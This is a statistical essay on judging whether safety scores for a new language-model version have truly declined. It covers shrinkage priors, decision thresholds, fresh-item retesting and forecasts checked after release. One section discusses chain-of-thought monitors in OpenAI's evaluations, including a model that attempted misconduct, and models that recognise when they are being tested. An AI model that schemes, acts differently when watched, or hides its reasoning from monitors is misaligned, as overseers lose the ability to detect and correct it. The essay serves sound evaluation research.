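H has 40 of the 10,700 items but accounts for about 40% of τ². It makes the categories look more variable, so the other categories' estimates shrink less. None of the differences would affect a decision here, but four items in an unrelated test halve F's estimated fall. H also reduces the shrinkage of its own estimate, which would be −0.20 if the developer estimated the prior from the other seven categories and then applied it to H.

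A formula in Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, shows what each choice risks. Let B be the weight on a category's own data, μ the value it is shrunk toward, and μ_g and τ_g the true average and spread for categories of its kind. The expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

(1 − B)² × [τ_g² + (μ − μ_g)²] + B² × s²

The table applies this to H, with both kinds of prior centred near zero.

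| True spread for categories like H | Typical error, shared prior | Typical error, own prior | Typical error, no shrinkage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.96 points | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 points | 4.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Even when the shared prior is wrong about the spread, its typical error is slightly smaller than that of the raw measurement, because 40 items give such a noisy result. This is a fair argument for shrinking H by some amount. But with a true spread of five points, the raw measurement is too high about as often as it is too low, while the shared prior puts the estimate near zero whatever the true change, which would hide nearly every serious decline.

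### Alternatives to one shared prior

The least drastic remedy is to put all categories on a common scale. For pass rates, the developer can use the log-odds scale. For other measures, such as a judge's marks out of ten, the developer can divide each change by its typical size in past releases. A common scale solves the problem of ceilings but helps little with H, whose estimate was still about −0.4 on the log-odds scale.

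The developer can also divide the categories into groups, each with its own prior:

θ_c ~ N(μ_g, τ_g²)

Here θ_c is the true change in category c, g is its group, and N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose A to D test capabilities and E to H test safety. The estimated spread is then 0.8 points for capabilities and 2.6 for safety, and the estimate of H's true change is −2.3. But four categories give very little information about their spread. Without H, the estimated spread of the other three safety categories would be zero, so the 2.6 comes entirely from H, the result it is supposed to help interpret.

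Another option is to shrink toward a prediction, as Fogliato and colleagues did. In the simplest version, one known fact about each category, called a covariate and written x_c, shifts the prior mean:

θ_c ~ N(β₀ + β₁x_c, τ²)

In the example where training targeted G, x_c would be 1 for G and 0 for the rest. β₁ would then take whatever value fits G, so G would keep its eight-point gain and would not raise the common average. However, G's estimate would get no benefit from shrinkage. To gain that benefit, the developer would need several targeted categories or results from earlier releases.

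A heavy-tailed prior, such as the Student distribution that Corani and colleagues used, allows for an occasional large change. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example. If it is centred on zero with half its probability within 0.96 points, H's estimate is −2.6 and A's is −0.98, which is almost the same as A's estimate under the normal prior. The regularized horseshoe, which *Unified implementation* tested, works similarly. Each category's spread is the common τ times its own multiplier, which is usually modest but sometimes very large, and a further term limits the largest changes. With heavy tails, however, the estimate for an extreme category depends on the shape of the tails, and eight categories provide almost no information about that shape.

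In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a more direct safeguard, limiting how far shrinkage can move any estimate. With a limit of one standard error, H can move only from −10 to −5.0. The other seven categories move by less than their limits, so the limit doesn't affect their estimates. The typical error for H then cannot exceed √2 standard errors, or 7.1 points, whatever its true change. However, this method gives only an estimate, not the probability that the category has got worse.

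Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, combined a shared and a separate prior. Their model, called EXNEX for exchangeability-nonexchangeability, is

θ_c ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability π_c

θ_c ~ N(m_c, v_c) with probability 1 − π_c

The developer updates π_c according to how likely the measured change is under each prior. For H, this example keeps μ and τ at their earlier values, uses H's own prior for the separate part, and sets π_c to 0.5. A measured fall of ten points is 1.8 times as likely under the separate prior as under the shared one, so the probability that H belongs under the separate prior rises from 50% to 64%. The estimate is 0.64 × (−5.0) + 0.36 × (−0.40), or about −3.4 points. If the developer had started with π_c at 0.9, the estimate would be −1.2 points. The choice of π_c matters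 more than the data here, because H would have to fall by about 17 points to raise the probability of the separate prior from 50% to 90%.

*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* includes an extension for two outcomes in each group of patients, a drug's toxicity and its effectiveness. The model can treat both outcomes, only one, or neither as exchangeable across groups. A developer who measures harmful answers and unnecessary refusals on each topic could use the same structure to share information across topics for refusals but not for harmful answers.

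Another kind of mixture gives some probability to a change of exactly zero. Scott Berry and Donald Berry proposed one in 2004 for drug trials that monitor many possible side effects. Their model grouped side effects by the body system they affect, so evidence of one heart problem made others more plausible. If H has a 50% prior chance of no change and otherwise follows its own prior, its estimate is −3.3 points, and the chance of no change falls to 34%. An exact zero is hard to believe for a retrained model, but it can stand in for changes too small to matter. The estimate again depends heavily on the prior chance of no change, and raising that chance to 90% would reduce H's estimated fall to 0.9 points.

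| Prior for H | Estimate | Chance of being worse | Chance H fell by over three points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared, estimated from the other seven | -0.2 | 61% | under 0.1% |
| Shared, estimated from all eight | -0.4 | 67% | 0.3% |
| Safety group only | -2.3 | 84% | 38% |
| Cauchy | -2.6 | 77% | 31% |
| Half no change, half own prior | -3.3 | 61% | 47% |
| EXNEX, half shared and half own prior | -3.4 | 83% | 46% |
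| Own prior | -5.0 | 92% | 71% |

H's result is less than twice as likely under the best-fitting prior as under the worst-fitting one, so the test can't show which row is right. A developer who publishes only one row has made a judgment about H that readers can't see.

To show how much depends on that judgment, Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, combine an informative prior with a weak one and find the tipping point, the weight on the informative prior at which the conclusion changes. For a developer using the EXNEX mixture, the chance that H fell by more than three points is below 10% only if the shared prior gets at least 92% of the prior weight. Readers can then judge whether that much confidence in the shared prior was justified.

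### Tests in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have argued for more than a decade about shared priors in basket trials, which test one drug on patients who have different cancers but the same genetic mutation. Each type of cancer forms a basket, often with fewer than 20 patients. The shared mutation is a reason to expect similar responses, but it doesn't guarantee them. In a trial of two drugs for tumours with excess HER2, a growth-related protein, response rates differed greatly between tumour types, according to *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020).

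Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, argued for hierarchical models in these trials because a drug's effect in one group may be informative about its effect in others. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, tested such models in simulations and concluded that they did not work well, because the outcomes contained too little information to show whether the groups should share information. They thought simple pooling might still be useful when there was a strong scientific reason to expect the drug to work equally well in every group.

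Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, measured the effect on error rates by simulating five baskets of 13 patients, with a response rate of 15% where the drug was ineffective and 45% where it worked. They set each method's threshold so that 10% of baskets would be false positives if the drug worked nowhere. When it worked in two to four baskets, the shared prior raised the false-positive rate in the others to between 22% and 42%, because the successful baskets pulled their estimates up. With EXNEX, the rate was at most 16% in these scenarios.

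Daniells and colleagues also proposed a modified EXNEX that sets each basket's chance of sharing information according to how closely its results resemble the others'. In the stricter of two versions, a basket shares only if its observed response rate exactly matches that of at least one other basket. The table shows results from 20,000 simulated trials per method, with each basket's true response rate drawn at random from 0% to 15% or from 35% to 50%.

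| Method | False positives | Real effects found | All five baskets correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate analysis | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Shared prior | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| Modified EXNEX, strict | 2.7% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

The shared prior doubled the false-positive rate compared with separate analysis, but it detected more of the real effects. EXNEX kept most of that gain with fewer false positives. These results suggest that a mixture is the better default when nobody knows how similar the groups are.

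The closest parallel to H is a version of the simulation in which baskets had 7 to 20 patients. When the drug worked only in the seven-patient basket, the analysis with the shared prior detected the effect 63.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% to 70.2% for the other methods. The loss was fairly small because a 30-point difference is large even for seven patients, and a ten-point fall in H would be much harder to detect.

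### Tests on patient subgroups and online experiments

*Unified implementation* compared several forms of shrinkage in larger trials. In one set of simulations, ten characteristics, such as sex or region, divided 1,000 patients into 25 overlapping subgroups. "One-way" models assumed exchangeability only among subgroups defined by the same characteristic, such as regions. "Global" models used the horseshoe prior and assumed exchangeability across all 25 subgroups. Across these simulations and another set with 15 subgroups, shrinkage reduced the overall typical error by 8% to 43%.

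The global models did better when the drug worked equally well in all subgroups, reducing the error by 41% to 43%, compared with 25% to 40% for the one-way models. When the drug's effects varied strongly between subgroups, the one-way models did better, reducing the error by 11% to 13%, compared with 8% to 11% for the global models.

Shrinkage made it easier to identify the one subgroup in which the drug failed, but it made the 95% intervals for that subgroup less reliable. The intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time without shrinkage, 82% to 93% with one-way models and 73% to 81% with global ones. The heavy tails of the horseshoe prior helped only slightly. The model with that prior identified the failing subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a global model with a normal prior.

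The same paper reanalysed a trial of 1,202 lymphoma patients. The new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 34% overall, but in the subgroup with the lowest-risk disease, which had only 40 such events, the rate was 17% higher with the new treatment (95% interval from 37% lower to 119% higher). All six shrinkage models instead estimated a reduction for this subgroup, of between 11% and 32%. Those estimates may well be right, but a reader who saw only them could not tell that the subgroup's own data showed a higher rate. The paper recommends showing both estimates.

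Li used 78 online experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS to test whether it helps to share information only among similar cases. Shrinking all the estimates toward one average reduced the mean squared error by only 1.2%, compared with roughly 15% for the Facebook messages, which were much more alike. Li's method instead shrinks each estimate toward those of a small set of other experiments with similar traffic and similar estimated effects. This reduced the error by 27.2% and improved the estimates for 82.4% of the experiments.

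The method finds similar effects using a prediction made without the target experiment's own result. Otherwise the same noise would influence both the measured effect and the choice of neighbours. A developer who grouped categories after seeing which scores fell would make this mistake. The size of Li's gain is uncertain because the study used one dataset, simulated new results from a model fitted to it, and used long-run averages in place of the true effects.

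None of these studies compared versions of a language model. The formulas still apply, as does the finding that a shared prior helps on average but gives a poor estimate for the group that is truly different. The gains may differ in size, because basket trials have a known biological reason for similar effects and Li had 78 experiments to choose neighbours from, while a typical system card has neither.

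### Priors from past releases

A developer's own history is the most obvious source of a better prior. The original EXNEX model uses only the current groups, as *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* notes in proposing an extension that adds earlier data. For model versions, the developer would rerun old versions on the current items with the current grader and calculate the change in each category at each release. If the average true change is zero, the spread for one category is

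τ² = average of y² − average of s²

Suppose H's measured changes over ten past releases had a typical size of 5.5 points, each with a standard error of 5. Then τ² is 30.25 − 25, or 5.25, and τ is 2.3 points. But the standard error of τ² is roughly (τ² + s²) × √(2/10), or 13.5, so the true spread could be zero or well over five points. Writing another 360 items and testing the old versions on them would reduce that standard error to about 3.5 and make measurements of future changes more precise.

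The developer can also use past releases to test a prior chosen for other reasons. The developer divides each past change, minus the prior mean, by √(τ² + s²). If the prior is right, about 95% of the results should be between −1.96 and 1.96. Small categories need a separate check, since a good fit in the large ones could hide a poor fit in the small ones. To compare two priors, the developer can calculate the ratio of each past change's likelihood under one to its likelihood under the other, then multiply the ratios. For H's shared and separate priors, the combined ratio from ten releases would typically be only two to one or four to one in favour of the right prior, depending on which it is. Pooling several similar severe categories would give a clearer answer, if they can reasonably share a prior with each other.

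A prior based on past version changes can mislead in several ways. Consecutive changes share a version, so if one release scores high by chance, its own change looks too good and the next one too bad. Fitting all the versions' scores in one model accounts for this. The developer may also have held back the snapshots with the worst declines. A prior based only on releases will then make large falls look rarer than they are among new candidates, so the history should include rejected snapshots. If the latest training run used a new method, its changes may not be exchangeable with earlier ones, which is a good reason to mix the historical prior with a wider one.

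Developers could test these priors on data they already have. They could draw 40 items at random from a category with thousands, estimate the change under each prior, and compare each estimate with the change on the full set. Repeating this across many categories and past versions would show which prior works best for small samples of ordinary categories, but not whether a severe category that has only ever had 40 items behaves the same way.

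## Deciding which categories to act on

A developer who has an estimate for every category still has to decide which ones to investigate before release. System cards rarely state a rule for this. For one set of tests in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says it would have investigated further after "more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories", but it doesn't say how large the deterioration would have to be.

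### A threshold based on costs

The calculation starts from the margin m, the smallest worsening that would matter. For each category, p is the probability that the score has truly fallen by more than m, given the data and the prior. If the posterior distribution is normal with mean e and standard deviation v, then

p = Φ((−m − e)/v)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

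The developer can go wrong in two ways. A false flag wastes the cost of an investigation, and a miss lets a harmful decline reach users. Flagging a category has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false flag), and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > (cost of a false flag) / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a real decline is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The developer then accepts up to nine unnecessary investigations for each real decline found. Unlike a Bonferroni threshold, this one doesn't depend on the number of categories, because testing more categories doesn't make a missed decline in any of them less serious.

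The table applies a margin of two points to the worked example. The last column uses the shared prior, with its mean and spread fixed at the DerSimonian-Laird estimates.

| Category | Measured change | Lower 95% limit | p-value | Chance of a fall over 2 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | -1.2 | -2.2 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| B | +0.5 | -0.5 | 0.853 | under 0.1% |
| C | +1.0 | -1.0 | 0.864 | under 0.1% |
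| D | -0.4 | -2.4 | 0.382 | 0.5% |
| E | +2.0 | -1.9 | 0.885 | 0.3% |
| F | -1.2 | -5.1 | 0.345 | 2.2% |
| G | +2.5 | -2.4 | 0.895 | 0.5% |
| H | -10.0 | -19.8 | 0.063 | 4.5% |

No category has even a 10% chance of having fallen by more than two points, so the developer flags nothing. With H's own prior, which has a spread of five points, that chance is 80% for H, and the developer flags it.

Even the shared prior leads to a flag on H if the developer allows for uncertainty about the prior's mean and spread. This full Bayesian analysis raises the figures to about 16% for H, 7% for F and 2% for A.

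For category A, the choice of margin matters more than the choice of prior. If the margin were one point instead of two, the chance that A has fallen by more than the margin would be 46%. The developer would flag A if the margin were anywhere below about 1.5 points.

Nobody can measure precisely how much worse a miss is than a false flag, but a rough ratio is often enough. Under H's own prior, flagging it is justified even if a miss is only a quarter as bad as a false flag. Under the fixed shared prior, flagging it is justified only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad. The ratio also depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to someone reading some failed answers, a low threshold makes sense because that takes little effort. Delaying a release is much worse, and if a delay were as bad as a miss, the threshold would be 50%.

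### A separate rule for severe categories

A ratio of nine seems low for H, because the category is severe and an investigation might begin with reading four answers. If a miss in H is 30 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 3%, and the developer flags H under either prior.

Another reason to treat H separately is that its 40 items hardly affect the decision. Before any testing, H has a 34% chance under its own prior of having fallen by more than two points. With a 10% threshold, the developer would flag it unless its measured score rose by more than five points. Under the fixed shared prior, the developer would flag it only after a measured fall of about 21 points.

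A simple count may work better in such a category. The developer could decide to investigate H whenever at least three more items get worse than get better. If 5% of items flip at random in each direction, this rule raises a false flag about 10% of the time. If the share getting worse rises enough to cause a true five-point fall, the rule catches it about 40% of the time, and it catches a ten-point fall about 70% of the time. These detection rates are still poor for a severe category, so the developer should also read every new failure, whatever the count.

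The developer has to fix the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who sees a ten-point fall in H can remove the flag by choosing the shared prior or raising the margin. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling language models unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, uses a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper calls the result exploratory because nobody had set the margin beforehand or shown that seven points was negligible.

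### Showing that a category has not got worse

Under the cost rule, the developer needs some evidence of a decline before acting. Under a non-inferiority test, which Krishnamachari recommends, the developer instead needs evidence that any decline is smaller than m before deciding not to act, so the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above −m.

With a two-point margin, only B, C and E pass in the worked example. Category A narrowly fails because its interval reaches −2.2. G fails even though its measured score rose by 2.5 points, because with only 160 items its interval reaches −2.4. A category fails when the developer has not ruled out a drop of more than two points, which can happen even if the category has not got worse.

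The non-inferiority test and the cost rule are closely related. If the prior is flat, so that the data alone determine the posterior, a category fails the test when the probability that its score fell by more than the margin exceeds 2.5%. The cost rule flags the same categories if it weights a miss 39 times as heavily as a false flag. Much of the practical difference between the two approaches comes from the prior and from this implied ratio.

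Drug regulators have long used these tests. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) illustrates a possible trial result in which a new drug is truly worse than the old one but still meets the standard, because the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. A is in this position with a three-point margin. A system card that reported only "non-inferior" would hide A's decline.

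According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant difference, the sponsor should admit this instead of choosing a margin that the trial can meet. The same advice applies to model testing. H would pass with a ten-point margin if the measured change were zero, but nobody would choose that margin on safety grounds. With a two-point margin and a 10% flip rate, H would need about 1,960 items to have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed.

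The draft also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In an ordinary test for a difference, this only hides an effect, but in a non-inferiority test it can make a worse treatment look acceptable. A safety test that is too easy has the same problem, since both versions will pass almost every item no matter how much worse the new one has become on harder prompts.

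The sponsor also can't justify a wider margin by citing expected advantages elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who hopes for better coding scores should not loosen the margin for self-harm. If coding does improve, the developer can weigh that gain against any safety loss in the release decision, where others can see the trade-off.

Some researchers already apply these tests to language models. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a three-point margin, about 16 of its 542 tasks, to judge whether compressed coding models are acceptably close to fuller versions. Its main verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a useful check but covers a narrow range. In a separate paired test, the adjusted p-values at two model sizes were 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

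### Wrong signs and overlapping intervals

A developer may want to know only whether a category has got better or worse. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, proposed the local false sign rate for this purpose. It is the probability of getting the direction wrong when forced to call the true change θ either positive or negative:

local false sign rate = min[P(θ ≥ 0), P(θ ≤ 0)]

In Stephens's example, an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being exactly zero and a 2% chance of being positive. The best guess is that it is negative, and the local false sign rate is the 5% chance that this guess is wrong. The local false discovery rate, the probability that the effect is exactly zero, is 3%. Stephens prefers the local false sign rate partly because an exact zero is often implausible and partly because the result depends less on the modelling assumptions.

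Under the fixed shared prior, the local false sign rate is about 2% for A and 33% for H, so the developer can be confident about the direction of A's change but not H's. The rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so a certain fall of a tenth of a point would have a lower rate than a probable fall of ten points. It is most useful for deciding which changes a system card can describe as improvements or declines, while decisions about harm need a margin for how large a decline matters.

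A common shortcut is to declare a difference only when the two versions' confidence intervals do not overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for ranking language models. If both versions score about 50%, their scores must differ by 3.1 points in category A, and by 31 points in category H, before the intervals stop overlapping.

Hariri and colleagues use a better method elsewhere in the same paper, dividing the difference by its own standard error. Readers who have only a chart can use narrower intervals. According to *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of statistics in ecology, checking whether 84% intervals overlap gives nearly the same result as a 5% significance test, at least when the two measurements are independent.

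A strict rule can be reasonable on a leaderboard, where announcing a false winner is usually the more serious error. With safety regressions, missing a real one is usually worse, and a strict rule makes that more likely.

### Which category comes first

A developer who can investigate only a few categories must rank them, and the ranking depends on the measure. H ranks first by measured change, with A and F tied for second. The order is A, H, F by p-value and H, F, A by the chance of a fall of more than two points.

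Sorting by measured change tends to put small, noisy categories near the top, while sorting by p-value tends to put large ones there. F and A have the same measured change, but F ranks higher in the last ordering because it has only 250 items, so its change is less certain and a serious fall is more likely. G appeared to improve and D appeared to decline, yet they have about the same chance of a serious fall.

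The last ordering is the most useful of the three, but it treats all declines beyond the margin as equally harmful. To decide what to investigate first, the developer should multiply each category's probability of a decline beyond the margin by the harm of missing one, then divide by the effort needed to investigate. If the harm rises steeply with the size of the decline, the developer can replace the probability with the expected decline beyond the margin. For H, this is 3.4 points under its own prior but less than 0.02 points under the fixed shared prior, so the difference between the results under the two priors becomes even larger.

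### Retesting with fresh items

The easiest first step is to rerun the four worsened items in H many times on each version. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an earlier study of small open models in which testing with one answer per item missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and falsely flagged 25% of those that had not. If the old version also fails these four items in half its attempts, much of the measured decline was chance.

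Rerunning the original items cannot show whether the whole category has got worse, because the developer selected the category for its poor results on those items. In the earlier example, random variation in the answers accounted for eight of the ten percentage points in H's flip rate, and lasting differences between the versions accounted for the other two. Even if the true change across all such prompts were zero, a rerun on the same 40 items would show a fall of about two points on average. If the answers never varied from run to run, the rerun would show the full ten-point fall again.

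Fresh items remove this bias. They should come from the same source as the originals, and the people writing them should not have seen the new version's failures, because they might write prompts like the ones it failed. Both versions have to answer the new items. At a 10% flip rate, 1,000 items give a standard error of one point. With 100 items the standard error is 3.2 points, which may be enough to detect a large decline, such as ten points.

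The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same principle in its tests of model reasoning. It uses one set of responses to choose which cases to include and another to calculate the score. Reusing the first set for the score would favour effects that sampling noise exaggerated.

If a developer averages old and new items together, the original bias remains but shrinks as the new set grows. For example, if the new items show no change, adding H's original 40 items produces a combined fall of 5 points with 40 new items, but 0.4 points with 1,000. A Bayesian developer can use both sets of results if the prior reasonably reflects how common real declines are.

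| Change on 1,000 fresh items | Chance of a fall over 2 points, shared prior | Same chance, own prior |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| -4 | 55% | 98% |

In both rows, the two priors lead to the same decision. They would still lead to different ones if the fresh items showed a fall of about 0.4 to 1.9 points, but that range is far narrower than before.

The developer should also decide beforehand when to stop adding data. Hariri and colleagues suggest stopping when the interval reaches a set width, a rule that doesn't depend on whether the result is favorable. Adding items until the flag disappears would eventually clear many categories that have truly declined. The EMA draft warns of a related problem in drug trials, where changing the planned sample size partway through can greatly inflate the error rate unless the analysis accounts for the change.

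Fixed test sets are still useful for checking whether a known fault has returned. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model or its prompts change. Such a set is less suitable for estimating the overall change, because developers chose some of the items based on earlier results. For example, OpenAI built the main disallowed-content tests in the GPT-5.4 card around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If some of those responses fell short only by chance, another version would tend to score better on those cases without being any safer.

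### Dividing a fixed testing budget

Suppose the developer can add 2,000 new items. Adding 250 to each category would lower H's standard error from 5.0 to 1.9 points but leave A's almost unchanged at 0.49. Adding 1,000 each to H and F, the two categories most likely to have fallen by more than the margin, would lower their standard errors to about 1.0 and 0.9. More items in B would help very little, since no plausible result would change the decision.

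When items differ in cost and categories in importance, the developer can minimise the weighted sum of the squared standard errors. For the categories chosen for retesting, the number of fresh items should then be proportional to

√(importance × flip rate / cost per item)

Suppose a squared error matters nine times as much in H as in F, but an H item costs four times as much because experts have to write it. With equal flip rates, H should get √(9/4), or 1.5, times as many items as F. A budget that would pay for 2,000 items in F alone would pay for about 430 in H and 285 in F, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.9 points.

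Expert items can take weeks to write, and a developer doesn't know which ordinary categories will need them until the first results arrive. For severe categories, it is safer to write a reserve set before the release and keep it away from the people training the model. Once the developer has used the set to guide changes to the model, the next release needs a new one.

### A flag that OpenAI investigated

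Sometimes an investigation finds a fault in the test. The GPT-5.4 card gives an unusually detailed example about chain-of-thought monitorability. This is how well another model, the monitor, can detect unsafe or deceptive behaviour from the reasoning a model writes before answering (its chain of thought).

OpenAI used 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. If the monitor flags 80% of cases with the behaviour, and its true negative rate falls from 90% to 60%, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.48.

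Averaged over all the tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking and slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking. Two groups of environments, Memory and Agentic Misalignment, showed substantial regressions. The whole decline in Agentic Misalignment came from Anti-Scheming, one of its three environments. OpenAI then read individual cases that the monitor had apparently got wrong.

In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for suspicious behaviour in general, while a separate grader looked for one particular failure. The monitor often flagged behaviour the grader did not count. It also missed some cases the grader counted, such as one in which the model attempted misconduct and then admitted it. The true positive rate was also noisy because it was based on few real cases.

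In Memory, the model received a hint that could bias its answer. Its reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. But the grader judged that the final answer had not changed, so the evaluation counted the flag as a mistake. This can happen because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, such tests count only cases where the hint changes the outcome and exclude those where it influences only the reasoning.

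OpenAI concluded that much of the Anti-Scheming regression and a substantial part of the Memory regression may come from these mismatches. It said it would leave both evaluations out of future cards until it had repaired them.

There is a good case for this. More data would not have fixed the mismatches, and readers would learn to ignore regressions if every release included a score known to be bad. The other two environments in the Agentic Misalignment group, Sabotage and ShadeArena, showed no decline, which also makes a general loss of monitorability less likely.

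OpenAI may have removed a true warning. A mismatch that affected both models equally would largely cancel out in a comparison, so GPT-5.4 must have produced more of the answers on which the monitor and grader disagree, which is a change in its behaviour even if the score measures it badly. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4's chains of thought were substantially shorter than GPT-5's in these two evaluations, but only slightly shorter across the whole set. Monitorability generally improves with longer reasoning, so shorter reasoning could have caused part of the decline. OpenAI accepts that it can't fully rule out another explanation in Memory, that the model overstates its use of the hint.

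Looking for test faults only after bad results adds to the risk, because faults that make a model look better will remain. GPT-5.4 improved on a group of tests with impossible tasks, but the card doesn't describe a similar manual review of that result. A fairer review would mix cases from both models and include improved categories, without telling reviewers which model produced each case.

OpenAI could also have kept the old scores in later cards with a warning until the repaired ones were ready. Having two versions of a score can be useful, as Xu and Wu show. They compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench, a test of following instructions, with 50 answers per prompt. The newer model's score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under looser scoring that tolerates format differences. Readers can see that the decline is real but almost entirely concerns exact formatting,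 which matters only to some users.

### What to publish

For each category, a system card should give the number of items, how many got worse and better, and the change in score with its interval. The two counts matter even when the overall score barely changes. Xu and Wu found that the IFBench score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of prompts.

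The card should also state the margin, the cost ratio, the prior and when the developer chose them, and show the unpooled figure beside any shrunken one. Xu and Wu label each item as improved, regressed, practically equivalent or inconclusive, and similar labels would suit categories. An item counts as improved or regressed only if its change is significant and at least as large as the margin. It counts as practically equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for its change lies within the margin on either side of zero. The inconclusive label is the important one because developers now tend to describe such categories as on par. In the worked example, with a two-point margin and exact tests, every category except B is inconclusive.

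In an entry for H, the developer might report that four of 40 items got worse and none got better, a change of −10 points with a 95% interval from −23 to +1. The entry would also include the chance of a fall of more than two points (5% under the fixed shared prior and 80% under H's own prior), the fact that the developer had flagged the category under its three-failure rule, the result on fresh items, and what the developer found on reading the failures. If the developer later withdraws the test, it should keep the last result in the card and add the reason for the withdrawal and the conditions for bringing the test back.

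## Checking estimated changes against behaviour after release

The only way to find out whether a change measured before release carries over to real use is to measure the same behaviour again after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release.

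### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI piloted this method in the GPT-5.4 card. The researchers took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. After release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to users.

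The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The three version changes gave 60 forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

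Most of these behaviours are rare, and some counts were zero, which would make the ratio between two rates infinite or undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore estimated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of bad replies and N the number checked. This is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. With 200,000 replies, zero bad replies give an estimated rate of 0.25 per 100,000 and one gives 0.75, so in the rarest categories a single bad reply can produce an apparent threefold change.

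Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested than conventional evaluations do. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of conventional evaluations as tests. If two versions respond differently to being tested, part of the measured change between them may not appear in real use.

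### Whether rates rose or fell

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on challenging prompts, which cover nine of the 20 categories. Across the three version changes, real rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

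Thirteen cases is a small sample. The simulation alone was right in five of them and the challenging prompts alone were right in none, so McNemar's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031. Three of those five cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts showed no change because none of the models gave any unsafe replies to them. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, and the p-value is 0.25.

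Among the 14 changes of less than 1.5 times, the simulation was right on eight and the challenging prompts on nine, so neither did much better than guessing. A developer who sees only a forecast doesn't know whether a category will fall into this group.

The study also compares the changes in OpenAI's March card for GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour after release. The table lists those changes, in points, beside the rates of bad replies in use, per 100,000.

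| Category | Change on challenging prompts | Rate in use, GPT-5.2 | Rate in use, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | -7.8 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Hate | -3.6 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual | -2.8 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Sexual/minors | -2.5 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Harassment | -2.0 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | -0.8 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | +3.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | +7.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

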